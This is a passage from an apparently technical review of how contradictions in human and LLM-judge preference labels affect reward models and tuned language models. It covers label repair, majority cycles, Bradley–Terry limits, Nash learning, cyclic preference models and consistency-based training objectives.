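Repair roughly doubled the number of training examples, from 14,800 to 30,900, which could have helped by itself. An experiment in the appendix shows that the added examples aren't the full explanation. With the repaired data cut down to the original size, transitivity was 96.3%, compared with 92.4% for the flipped labels, and commutativity was 88.9%, compared with 79.6%.

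But another explanation is possible. If the repaired data lists every pair in both orders, it trains the model on commutativity directly, even if the ranking is poor. Liu and colleagues didn't test a model on the flipped labels with swapped copies added, so their results don't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of showing both orders.

The small gains are also uncertain. The original model's transitivity was 81.1% in the main experiment and 84.7% in the appendix, while the commutativity of the model tuned on flipped labels was 88.4% in the main experiment and 79.6% in the appendix. These differences are at least as large as the gains from repair in the main experiment, and the paper gives no error bars. Still, repair improved both properties in every comparison the researchers ran, including those with the other ranking methods.

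The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, where the task was to choose the more relevant document for a search query. Transitivity rose from 74.2% to 86.7% after tuning on flipped labels and to 91.3% after repair. This dataset suits REPAIR particularly well because its labels came from rankings by GPT-3.5, so there was a real ranking to recover. That may not be true of choices by several people.

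When the researchers used these models to sort documents, the correlation with the reference ranking rose from 0.187 to 0.581 after tuning on flipped labels, and to 0.610 after repair. Here too, most of the gain came from learning the task.

Repair made the model's preferences more consistent but did not make it noticeably better at predicting people's choices. Its agreement with people went from 70.3% to 70.1% in the main experiment, from 71.3% to 69.1% in the test with equal amounts of data, and from 74.7% to 75.0% on documents. If repair had corrected many wrong labels, this agreement should have risen.

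### Real noise and artificial noise

The experiment has no model tuned on the original, unflipped labels, so it can't show whether real annotators' contradictions do harm or whether repairing them helps. There was little to repair in the original labels, since 98.4% of five-item sets had no cycle.

This doesn't mean the labels were nearly free of mistakes. If every pair were compared and 10% of the labels were wrong at random, only about 55% of five-item sets would have no cycle. With Liu and colleagues' flipped labels, the figure was 87.6%, probably because many pairs had no label and a missing comparison can't complete a cycle. Missing comparisons may also hide errors in the original labels.

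People tend to be inconsistent about close calls, and these errors may stay hidden. Reversing two neighbouring summaries in a ranking creates no cycle, so REPAIR has no contradiction to correct. A random flip is more likely to affect a pair that is far apart in the ranking, where other comparisons can outweigh it. REPAIR may therefore be best at correcting the mistakes that annotators make least often.

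Wu found that it also matters for reward models which pairs are mislabeled. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest differences in score left the reward signal mostly intact, but flipping them on the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. Annotators who were guessing on those close pairs would get about half of them right, so real noise there should do less damage than Wu's test, which flipped every one.

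### Removing cycles from an LLM judge's labels

The labels that developers use increasingly come from language models, which also contradict themselves. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering out these contradictions would produce a more consistent LLM judge. Their teacher model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared 14 models' answers to each question in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. They used its choices to tune a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested that judge on answers from seven other models.

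Yu and colleagues represent each choice as an arrow between two answers. If the teacher changes its choice when the order of the answers is swapped, they treat the pair as a tie and draw arrows in both directions. They then look for groups of three or more answers in which you can get from any answer to any other by following the arrows. A group counts as non-transitive unless all its pairs are ties.

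Their filter ranks the answers in each such group by their number of wins and removes the labels that disagree with this ranking. Unlike REPAIR, it doesn't write any new labels. About 80% of the data remains. These are the shares of answers that belonged to a non-transitive group, averaged over five sets of questions and including a second model that the researchers tuned in the same way:

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
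|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.5% | 70.3% |
| All the teacher's labels | 64.3% | 60.6% |
| Filtered labels | 50.5% | 48.1% |

The teacher's own rate was 68.0%. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, tuning on contradictory labels made both models more consistent. But filtering then made a much larger difference than REPAIR did, a reduction of 13.8 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Llama.

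Yu and colleagues also removed 20% of the labels at random, which had almost no effect. On matching training and test questions, Qwen's average rate was 59.9% with all the labels, 60.1% after random removal and 46.7% after filtering. This is the best evidence here that contradictory labels contribute to a model's contradictions, because only removing those labels lowered the rate.

The high percentages don't mean that half of all triples were cycles, because two ties and one clear preference are enough to make three answers count as non-transitive. Brocai and Becker argue that this pattern can be reasonable, however. A single order effect can also put several answers into a group.

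Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker position bias. When the teacher picks whichever answer comes first, the full dataset contains two labels that reward choosing by position, and the filter removes at least one.

The gain was also much smaller when the prompt let the judge declare a tie. Qwen's average rate fell only from 78.5% to 75.1% in that case, and it rose on one of the five question sets. In the main experiment, the judge's agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. As with REPAIR, the judge became more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

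### What a forced ranking discards

Some contradictions are not mistakes. Yu and colleagues give the example of three answers judged on rigour, vividness and richness:

| Answer | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

If people prefer the answer that wins on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though each choice follows the same sensible rule. Each answer has one win and one loss, so REPAIR would treat all three as tied and write no labels for them. Yu and colleagues' filter would also remove all three labels. A model trained on the result would learn nothing about how people trade off the criteria.

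A ranking also hides how divided people are. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a detailed one. A model trained on all 100 labels has the lowest loss when it gives the short answer a probability of 0.6. REPAIR would replace the labels with a single verdict for the short answer, and the loss would then be lowest at a probability of 1. The new data would be consistent, but a developer could no longer tell from it that 40% of annotators preferred the detailed answer.

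Removing inconsistent annotators can also shift the result. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave lower harm scores, so excluding them produces a stricter standard of harm. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but others may have been more permissive or have distinguished more sharply between mild and severe requests.

Li and colleagues treat such disagreement as information. They found the most disagreement on prompts of medium to high harmfulness, and people who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher scores. Safety models also predicted individual ratings better when the researchers adapted them to each annotator. But personal characteristics explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of them. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Much of the remaining disagreement could be either noise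 or differences that the study didn't measure.

Asking annotators some questions twice would help distinguish real disagreements from unstable answers. Two annotators who disagree but each repeat their own choice probably have different preferences, while an annotator who keeps changing their answer may not have a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Developers could then give less weight to the unstable answers and keep the stable disagreements. Neither REPAIR nor Yu and colleagues' filter can distinguish stable disagreements from mistakes.

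## Majority cycles and the single reward score

Pooling the votes of consistent annotators can create majority cycles, which a reward model can't represent because it gives each response a single score. Several newer methods can represent these cycles, but they don't make the tuned model's own judgments more consistent.

### Three consistent annotators

Suppose three annotators rank three answers to the same prompt. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The majority votes then form a cycle:

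| Pair | Votes | Log-odds of the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 to 1 for A | ln 2, or 0.69 |
| B against C | 2 to 1 for B | ln 2, or 0.69 |
| C against A | 2 to 1 for C | ln 2, or 0.69 |

This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another are the difference between their scores. Around a cycle, those differences cancel out:

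(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The log-odds in the table add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. No three scores can reproduce these votes, and collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't help.

A developer can still fit a reward model to these votes. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Here every answer wins three of its six votes, so all three get the same score and the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if the annotators had no preference. With equal scores, reinforcement learning does not favour any of the three answers, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps their relative probabilities where they were.

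Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of vote shares exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Votes can break this rule without forming a majority cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 2 to 1. The majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop add up to ln 2 + ln 2 − ln 2 = ln 2. For an exact fit, A would have to beat C by 4 to 1.

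### When scores can match the majority

A developer might settle for scores that rank answers correctly, even if the predicted percentages are off. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study this weaker requirement in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They define a reward model as capturing a set of preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, it gives the preferred answer a higher score. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such a reward model exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

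No reward score r can match a majority cycle, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If there is no cycle, some answer must beat all the others. We can give that answer the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

However, the theorem only guarantees that suitable scores exist, and Bradley–Terry training may not find them. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, X, Y. Most annotators rank Z first, so Z beats each of the other answers by 3 to 2. But X beats Y by 5 to 0, which gives X seven total wins, Z six and Y two. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores follow total wins, so X gets the highest score.

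Ranking options by total wins is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses this connection to argue that standard RLHF can pass over an answer that most people rank first.

Something similar can happen when annotators agree about which answers are better but find some differences harder to notice. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best answer, B is second and C is third, and B's advantage over C is much easier to see than A's advantage over either. With one choice of numbers, A beats B and C about 60% of the time each, while B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But if each pair is compared 100 times, A wins about 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins about 128, so the fitted scores put B first.

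*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof of one exception, that RLHF does follow the majority if a single annotator labels each comparison. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons were labeled this way, but the "majority" is then one person, whose ranking can't contain a cycle even if a larger group's votes would.

### How likely a cycle is

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. In their simplest model, every annotator independently picks a ranking at random. Three annotators can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18.

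A cycle becomes more likely as the number of answers grows. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate triples, and the probability that at least one triple has a cycle is 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. For 150 answers it is 94%. The true probabilities are higher, because cycles can also form between answers in different triples. By the theorem, with three or more annotators, the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as answers are added.

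The paper extends the result to the Luce model, since people don't pick rankings uniformly at random. Each answer has a weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight, so better answers tend to come first. The theorem still holds as long as all the weights stay between two fixed limits.

This extension weakens the paper's conclusion. An annotator in the Luce model ranks answer i above answer j with this probability:

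P(i above j) = λ(i) / (λ(i) + λ(j))

That is the Bradley–Terry formula, with ln λ as the score. A reward model could therefore represent a whole population of such annotators perfectly. The cycles appear because the theorem keeps the number of annotators fixed, and a small panel's majority often differs from the population's. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a panel of three will favour B about 35% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 101.

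In Liu, Long and colleagues' model, the majority votes of a few annotators over a great many answers will almost certainly contain at least one cycle. This does not establish their broader conclusion that reward models are very unlikely to capture human preferences accurately. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* misreports this result as a finding that cycles become more likely with more annotators.

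The limits on the weights prevent any answer from being vastly better than the rest, however many are added, so a long list must include many answers of nearly equal quality. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that cycles are much more likely when all the votes are close. Many of the cycles in the theorem may therefore involve answers that hardly differ, where a wrong score does little harm.

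Cycles can also occur in large populations, but how often depends on the assumptions. If every way of dividing the population among the six possible rankings of three options is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is exactly 1 in 16, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012). A simulation of the same case by Liu, Long and colleagues gave about 6%.

### Evidence from real votes

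Elections and other collections of rankings suggest that cycles at the top are uncommon. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of the elections had an option that beat every other option, and another 8% had one that never lost but tied at least once. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other, which is only possible if there is a cycle. For rankings of cities, this share was 35%. Some of the other 94% of elections may have had cycles among lower-placed options.

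Xing analysed people's votes between language models on Chatbot Arena. After excluding ties and pairs of models with few votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs, covering 32 models. Xing split the log-odds into a part that one score per model can explain and a cyclic remainder, then measured the remainder's share of the total squared size.

The share was 4.2%. In votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model, which have a loop component only because of sampling noise, the share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. So the actual votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but only slightly. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that using a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. In the example with three annotators, the loss would be about 0.08 bits, some 60 times as much.

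Even this small departure doesn't show that the votes contain a majority cycle. In the earlier example where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 2 to 1, the loop component is 11% of the total, and there is no majority cycle. The Arena votes also combine many prompts, so if one model is best at code, another at poetry and a third at history, their overall results could form a cycle even if people agreed about every answer.

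*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found another departure from the Bradley–Terry model, one that can occur without cycles. In 1.8 million Arena votes, comparisons between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted, possibly because people judge nearly identical answers on the few details that differ. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard order.

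Neither study counts majority cycles among answers to a single prompt, which are the cycles that matter for a reward model. Counting them would require several people to compare every pair of answers to a prompt. This would be expensive, since ten answers form 45 pairs, and five annotators per pair would mean 225 judgments for one prompt.

### Nash learning

If cycles do matter, one option is to stop using scores. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts how often people will prefer the first. Two language models then play a game in which each answers the same prompt and the preference model compares their answers. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither language model can win more often by changing how it answers.

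In the example with three annotators, a player that always gives answer A is easy to beat, because its opponent can always give C and win two-thirds of the time. Suppose instead that the opponent gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. These are the chances of winning with each answer, counting identical answers as a 50% chance:

- A wins with probability a/2 + 2b/3 + c/3 = 1/2 + (b − c)/6
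- B wins with probability a/3 + b/2 + 2c/3 = 1/2 + (c − a)/6
- C wins with probability 2a/3 + b/3 + c/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/6

If a player's probabilities a, b and c of giving the three answers are not all equal, at least one answer has a win rate above 1/2 against that mix, and the other player can exploit this. The only equilibrium is for both players to give each answer a third of the time. Standard RLHF could leave the probabilities at, say, 70%, 20% and 10% if the starting model had those probabilities.

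The equilibrium is less intuitive when the majorities differ in size. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, but B beats C only 60% of the time and C beats A only 60% of the time. A player at equilibrium gives A and B one-sixth of the time each, and C two-thirds of the time. C is the most common answer, even though its win is narrow, because it beats A.

Liu, Long and colleagues see this mixing as a way of preserving minority preferences. They prove that the equilibrium mixes answers if and only if no answer beats all the others. This result, like their others, assumes no ties and a negligible penalty for drifting from the starting model. With random rankings or the Luce model, the chance that one answer beats all the others falls slowly towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, halving that chance takes about four times as many answers.

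When one answer beats every other, Nash learning protects minorities no better than RLHF does. In another of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle, and a fourth is preferred to them by 53%, 52% and 51% of people. The equilibrium is to give the fourth answer every time, although nearly half of people prefer the other answer in each comparison. Nash learning's advantage over RLHF is that it reliably finds the majority's winner, such as Z in the example with five annotators.

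*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses voting theory to recommend the same equilibrium, known in that field since the 1960s as a maximal lottery.

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A preference model that reads answers in pairs has to process every pair, so its cost grows with the square of the number of answers. Its prediction can also change when the answers swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model, which processes each answer once and gives it a list of numbers in place of a single score. In the simplest version there are two numbers, u and v, and the log-odds are:

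log-odds(A beats B) = u(A) × v(B) − v(A) × u(B)

Swapping A and B only reverses the sign, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. If v is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes u(A) − u(B), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The two numbers can represent a cycle if they are coordinates that place A, B and C evenly around a circle, going anticlockwise. Each answer then beats the next by the same amount. With a radius of about 0.89, the formula gives log-odds of ln 2 for each pair, which exactly reproduces the three annotators' votes.

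The researchers tested this on artificial cycles, made by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. For example, one answer might beat another on honesty but lose to a third on helpfulness. The general preference model predicted 100% of the choices in all four test sets, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. The paper compares the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but no single score could exceed 67% on a three-way cycle, because any ranking must get at least one of the three choices wrong.

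The model also did better on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer good answers to bad ones. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, Gemma-2B, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. A single score per answer could rank every good answer above the bad one, so these gains are not evidence that human preferences contain cycles. The extra numbers may just make the model more flexible or easier to train.

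The results for tuned models are mixed. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used both kinds of preference model to tune Llama-3-8B, with two training methods and two sizes of preference model. After three rounds, the models tuned with the general preference model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval in all four comparisons. But their answers were longer, and they had lower win rates in all four when the test corrected for length. In one comparison, their average answer was 3,249 tokens long, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry version.

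### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Real preferences might combine a cycle with a clear ranking, as when three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a general preference model with two numbers per answer can't represent this. The model places answers on a circle, where each answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and three answers that form a cycle never fit within half a turn. Longer lists of numbers help, but the paper proves that for any fixed length, no fourth answer can beat all the answers in some cycles.

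Their solution is to add the two kinds of model together:

log-odds(A beats B) = (r(A) − r(B)) + cyclic part

The fourth answer wins regardless of the cyclic part if its score, r, is high enough. In tests with artificial preferences of this kind, the combined model learned faster and ended up more accurate than a general preference model with four numbers per answer.

On RewardBench 2, a harder test in which a model has to pick the best of four answers, the gains were small. These are the average scores, using the better of two sizes for each of the newer models:

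| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

With the larger base model, the general preference model had no advantage over single scores. The separation between the ranking and the cyclic part was also incomplete. In theory, the cyclic part contains no ranking if its numbers average zero, but in the trained Gemma model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ranking.

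They also designed a tuning method that starts with the ranking and gradually brings in the cycles. In round t, it multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no influence in the first round and half its normal weight in the fourth. With the Gemma-based preference models, this method reached a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. An existing tuning method reached 42.1% with the general preference model and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry scores. Part of the gain comes from the new tuning method, so the gain doesn't measure the value of representing cycles alone.

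### Cycles across several criteria

Criteria can act as voters, as annotators do. In Yu and colleagues' example, answers are judged on rigour, vividness and richness. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measurements such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters and looked for majority cycles among language models. It found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 exam subjects. The search covered many combinations of three measurements and three models, and one cycle was enough for a subject to count, so the result doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic.

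Judging each criterion separately should therefore remove some cycles. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, tested this with an LLM judge that compared answers to 100 prompts using checklists. The judge produced fewer cycles when it assessed each checklist item separately than when it gave one overall verdict, but it still produced some.

Separate criteria make the game harder to solve. Suppose answer X always beats Y on accuracy, and Y always beats X on style. If the opponent chooses first, the player can copy its choice and win half the time on both criteria. But if the player chooses first, the opponent can pick both its own answer and the criterion. The player's best choice is to give X and Y equally often, which wins only 25% of the time in the worst case. With one criterion, it doesn't matter who chooses first, and Nash learning relies on this.

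*Back to Blackwell* proposes a different goal, the maximum-entropy Blackwell winner. This is the model that does best when an adversary chooses the criterion for each prompt as well as the opponent, but pays a penalty if the opponent drifts too far from the starting model:

value of a model = lowest possible (win rate on the chosen criterion + β × opponent's drift)

The penalty gives the best opponent a known formula, which raises the starting model's probability of answers that do well against the model being trained. The worst criterion is easy to find by checking each one. Developers therefore need to train only one language model, using an algorithm the paper calls PROSPER.

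Tuning Qwen2.5-7B with PROSPER on an LLM judge's feedback raised its Arena-Hard score from 42.4 to 49.2, while an earlier method that combines the checklist into one score reached 42.5. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected score rose from 25.3 to 37.6, but a simpler version of PROSPER with a single overall verdict reached 38.2, so separate criteria didn't help on every benchmark. Average performance on five tests of other abilities fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.7. None of the feedback came from people, so the experiment concerns contradictions in an LLM judge rather than disagreements between annotators.

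### Problems that remain without cycles

Some objections to reward models from voting theory don't depend on cycles. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested methods for fitting reward models against basic requirements for voting rules. One requirement is that if everyone prefers A to B, A should rank higher. They showed that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate even this when the score must be a weighted sum of an answer's features. They also designed fitting methods with better guarantees.

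Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, point to a problem with comparisons themselves, which record which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose a model must use the same strategy for three questions because it can't tell which kind of question it is facing. These numbers, which follow the pattern of the paper's example, show how useful each strategy's answers are:

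| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The careful strategy is the most useful overall, but RLHF would choose the direct strategy because it beats the careful one on two questions out of three and has the most wins in total. This happens even though there are no cycles and nobody disagrees or makes a mistake.

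Zhao and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can avoid this problem in general, even with unlimited and perfectly accurate data. In the worst case, the best available model is better than the tuned one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This limit also applies to Nash learning and general preference models, since they too learn from comparisons. Asking people to rate how good an answer is could supply the missing information, although such ratings can also be unstable.

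### Representing cycles and removing contradictions

The methods in this section are meant to represent people's preferences accurately, including any cycles. This goal can conflict with making a tuned model's own judgments consistent. A general preference model that learns the three annotators' votes perfectly has a transitivity score of 0% on those three answers, though it satisfies commutativity by design.

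The tuned model doesn't automatically inherit either property. Like RLHF, Nash learning rewards a model for the answers it writes and doesn't test which of two answers it would choose if asked, so even a model at an exact equilibrium could contradict itself.

Other developers treat cycles as errors. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) removes them from an LLM judge's feedback before training, assuming that a true ranking exists and that most cycles are random mistakes. It acknowledges that the method could also discard genuine preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes cycles in preference data to near ties, subjective questions and disagreements between groups of annotators. It corrects conflicting labels or gives them less weight, using a reward model that the developers check against human judgments. This makes sense for near ties but may hide a real disagreement between groups.

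The right approach depends on where the cycle comes from. A cycle that comes from a single judge contradicting itself on a factual question isn't worth preserving, but removing one that comes from three groups of people with different priorities means deciding whose priorities count. The several rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose inside one model would be an intermediate case, since they could conflict within a single model as the priorities of different groups do.

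Single scores don't guarantee consistency across prompts either. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gave reward models pairs of instructions with similar wording that called for different answers. A consistent reward model should score each answer higher with its own instruction than with the other one, but standard reward models did this much less reliably than people. They also found that models tuned with more consistent reward models gave more useful answers.

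Even a consistent model should sometimes give cyclic answers. If a user describes the three annotators and asks which answer most of them prefer in each pair, the correct replies are A over B, B over C and C over A. The same replies would be contradictory if the user had asked which answer is better by one fixed standard. A training signal for consistency would have to distinguish these two questions.

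## Training on single answers and training on related answers

*It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures of language models to the per-example objectives used in both instruction tuning and RLHF, which score each answer separately from the answers to related prompts. If this is why tuned models contradict themselves, cleaner labels and richer reward models won't solve the problem, and developers will have to score related answers together.

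### The argument against per-example objectives

Both training goals are sums over separate prompts:

instruction tuning: maximise Σ log p(example answer | prompt)

RLHF: maximise Σ average reward(prompt, answer)

RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model is another sum of the same kind. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Instruction tuning and RLHF add up scores for separate prompts.
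2. Consistency is a relation between answers to different prompts, so no term in these sums measures it.
3. The training data contain too few groups of related prompts to teach the relation indirectly.
4. Models don't reliably generalise from the prompts they have seen to the related prompts they haven't.

Two hypothetical models each answer four questions: "tea or coffee?" and "coffee or cocoa?", each in both orders. The training examples favour tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa. The first model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in both orders of the tea question and 0.1 in both orders of the cocoa question. The second gives it 0.9 whenever the correct drink is listed first and 0.1 whenever it is listed second. Both models have a loss of 4.82, but the first picks the same drink in both orders 82% of the time and the second only 18%.

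A per-example objective is compatible with consistency. If either model learned all four answers perfectly, its loss would fall to zero and its contradictions would disappear. Contradictions can remain when learning is imperfect, when some of the prompts are missing, or when several answers could receive a high reward. Pres, Li and colleagues give the example of one user who suggests that MSG, a flavour enhancer, is safe and another who suggests that it is harmful. A model that agrees with each user may please both, and only someone who compares the two replies will notice the contradiction.

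The claim about missing data is plausible for preferences. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, or 4,900 prompts if each pair is asked in two orders and two wordings. They also form 19,600 triples, each of which could contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues used a dataset of human summary comparisons that averages about six comparisons per text. But this shortage is easy to fix, because swapping two options or replacing "better" with "worse" takes a program almost no computation. Pres, Li and colleagues' worry that developers are running out of public text therefore matters much less here.

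### How far ordinary tuning generalises

The claim about generalisation is the weakest of the four. Pres, Li and colleagues accept that consistency can emerge from per-example training if the data are regular and varied enough and the model is flexible enough. They doubt this happens reliably, and cite the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A.

Some of the same researchers ran a cleaner test in *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026). They tuned a model on 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The training data included sequences of flips for every coin, but gave the bias as a number for only 50 of them. The model learned to produce realistic flips for all 100 coins, so in principle it could have worked out the missing biases.

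The model mostly failed to state biases that matched its own flips. The researchers measured the match using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always giving the average. The score was −0.23 on 40 of the flips-only coins and 0.24 on the other ten. They then used only the group of 40 to reward the model for stating biases that predicted its own flips. The scores rose to 0.65 on those coins and 0.64 on the other ten, so the improvement carried over to coins left out of this training. A reward that connected two kinds of answer had therefore taught the model something that per-example tuning had not.

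By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that tuning Llama-3-8B on noisy comparisons made its choices much more transitive and commutative, even though the loss never compared two of the model's answers. Learning to tell good summaries from bad ones was apparently enough to improve these two properties, but not negation invariance.

Generalisation therefore makes some related answers consistent but not others. It seems to do so where a better grasp of the task makes the answers agree as a side effect. Ordinary tuning may achieve even less, because Liu and colleagues trained their model on comparison questions, whereas most RLHF data consist of replies to everyday requests.

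The proposal from Pres, Li and colleagues also depends on generalisation, because no developer can train on every group of related prompts. They hope that training on some relations will make models respect others, much as instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions they have never seen. The results on the ten held-out coins offer some support for this, but only for one kind of relation.

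### Training from written principles

Teaching a model one standard to apply everywhere might also make its answers consistent. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models and that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, around five values. If a model applied such a document to every prompt, many of its answers would agree even if no training signal compared them.

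Training can still treat each example separately. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one pipeline for training a model from a constitution. The researchers first tune the model on synthetic documents that describe the rules. Next, they have a model answer questions with the constitution in its instructions, and tune on those answers with the constitution removed, so that the rules have to come from the model's weights. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a reward from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which checks each answer against the constitution. None of these stages involves comparing the answers to two related prompts.

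*Self-CTRL* provides some evidence that this sort of training can make a model more consistent anyway. Llama-3.1-8B often broke its own stated rules. One rule was not to produce discriminatory content, but the model complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The researchers had Gemini read the stated rules and write requests that Llama should refuse under them. Llama refused 36% of these requests.

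The researchers then trained the model to follow its rules by rewarding pairs in which the response followed the rule. This raised the figure to 62%. But a baseline similar to Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method in which a language model judges each response, did slightly better without access to the stated rule. On this test, scoring rules and responses together had no advantage over scoring responses alone. Part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often, since that would fit any rule that calls for a refusal.

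Training in the opposite direction, by leaving the model's behaviour unchanged and rewarding rules that described it accurately, worked much better. The model then refused 92% of the requests that it would refuse according to its rules. Scoring related answers together therefore helped by making the model describe itself more accurately, which a judge of single responses cannot reward.

Written rules don't guarantee consistent judgments either. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares a model's verdict under a whole set of rules with its verdicts under each rule separately, and reports that they often conflict. Supervised tuning on consistent examples generalised poorly to new scenarios, so the paper switches to reinforcement learning that rewards consistency.

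Broad principles also leave many comparisons open. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) argues that an instruction to be helpful and honest can't settle borderline cases when a model classifies conversations. Its definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. That definition goes into the model's prompt and isn't used for training, but training on broad principles has the same problem. Honesty doesn't determine which of two jokes is funnier, so a model could follow every principle in a constitution and still prefer joke A to joke B, B to C, and C to A.

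Nobody seems to have counted preference cycles before and after training on written principles. I expect the largest effect on moral choices, where the principles apply to the options.

### Adding a score for agreement

Pres, Li and colleagues propose keeping the usual objective and adding a weighted score for consistency:

objective = usual objective + λ × average of φ(related prompts, their answers)

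The function φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they conflict, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Their examples cover sycophancy and factual knowledge rather than preference cycles, but the same template gives a score for each of the three properties:

- Swapped order: φ is −1 if "A or B?" and "B or A?" produce different winners.
- Negation: φ is −1 if the model names the same item as both the better and the worse one.
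- Transitivity: φ is −1 if the winners of "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" are A, B and C, or B, C and A.

In all other cases φ is 0. Training uses the average score over the answers that a model might give. Let p be the probability that the model picks A when A comes first, q the probability that it picks A when B comes first, and w the probability that it names A as the worse option when A comes first. For the three items, let a, b and c be the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The averages are:

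order score = −[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

negation score = −[pw + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

transitivity score = −[abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)]

Suppose the training data contain the question "A or B?" with the answer "A", but not the question with B first. The model currently has p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. With λ at 1, it could become more consistent in two ways:

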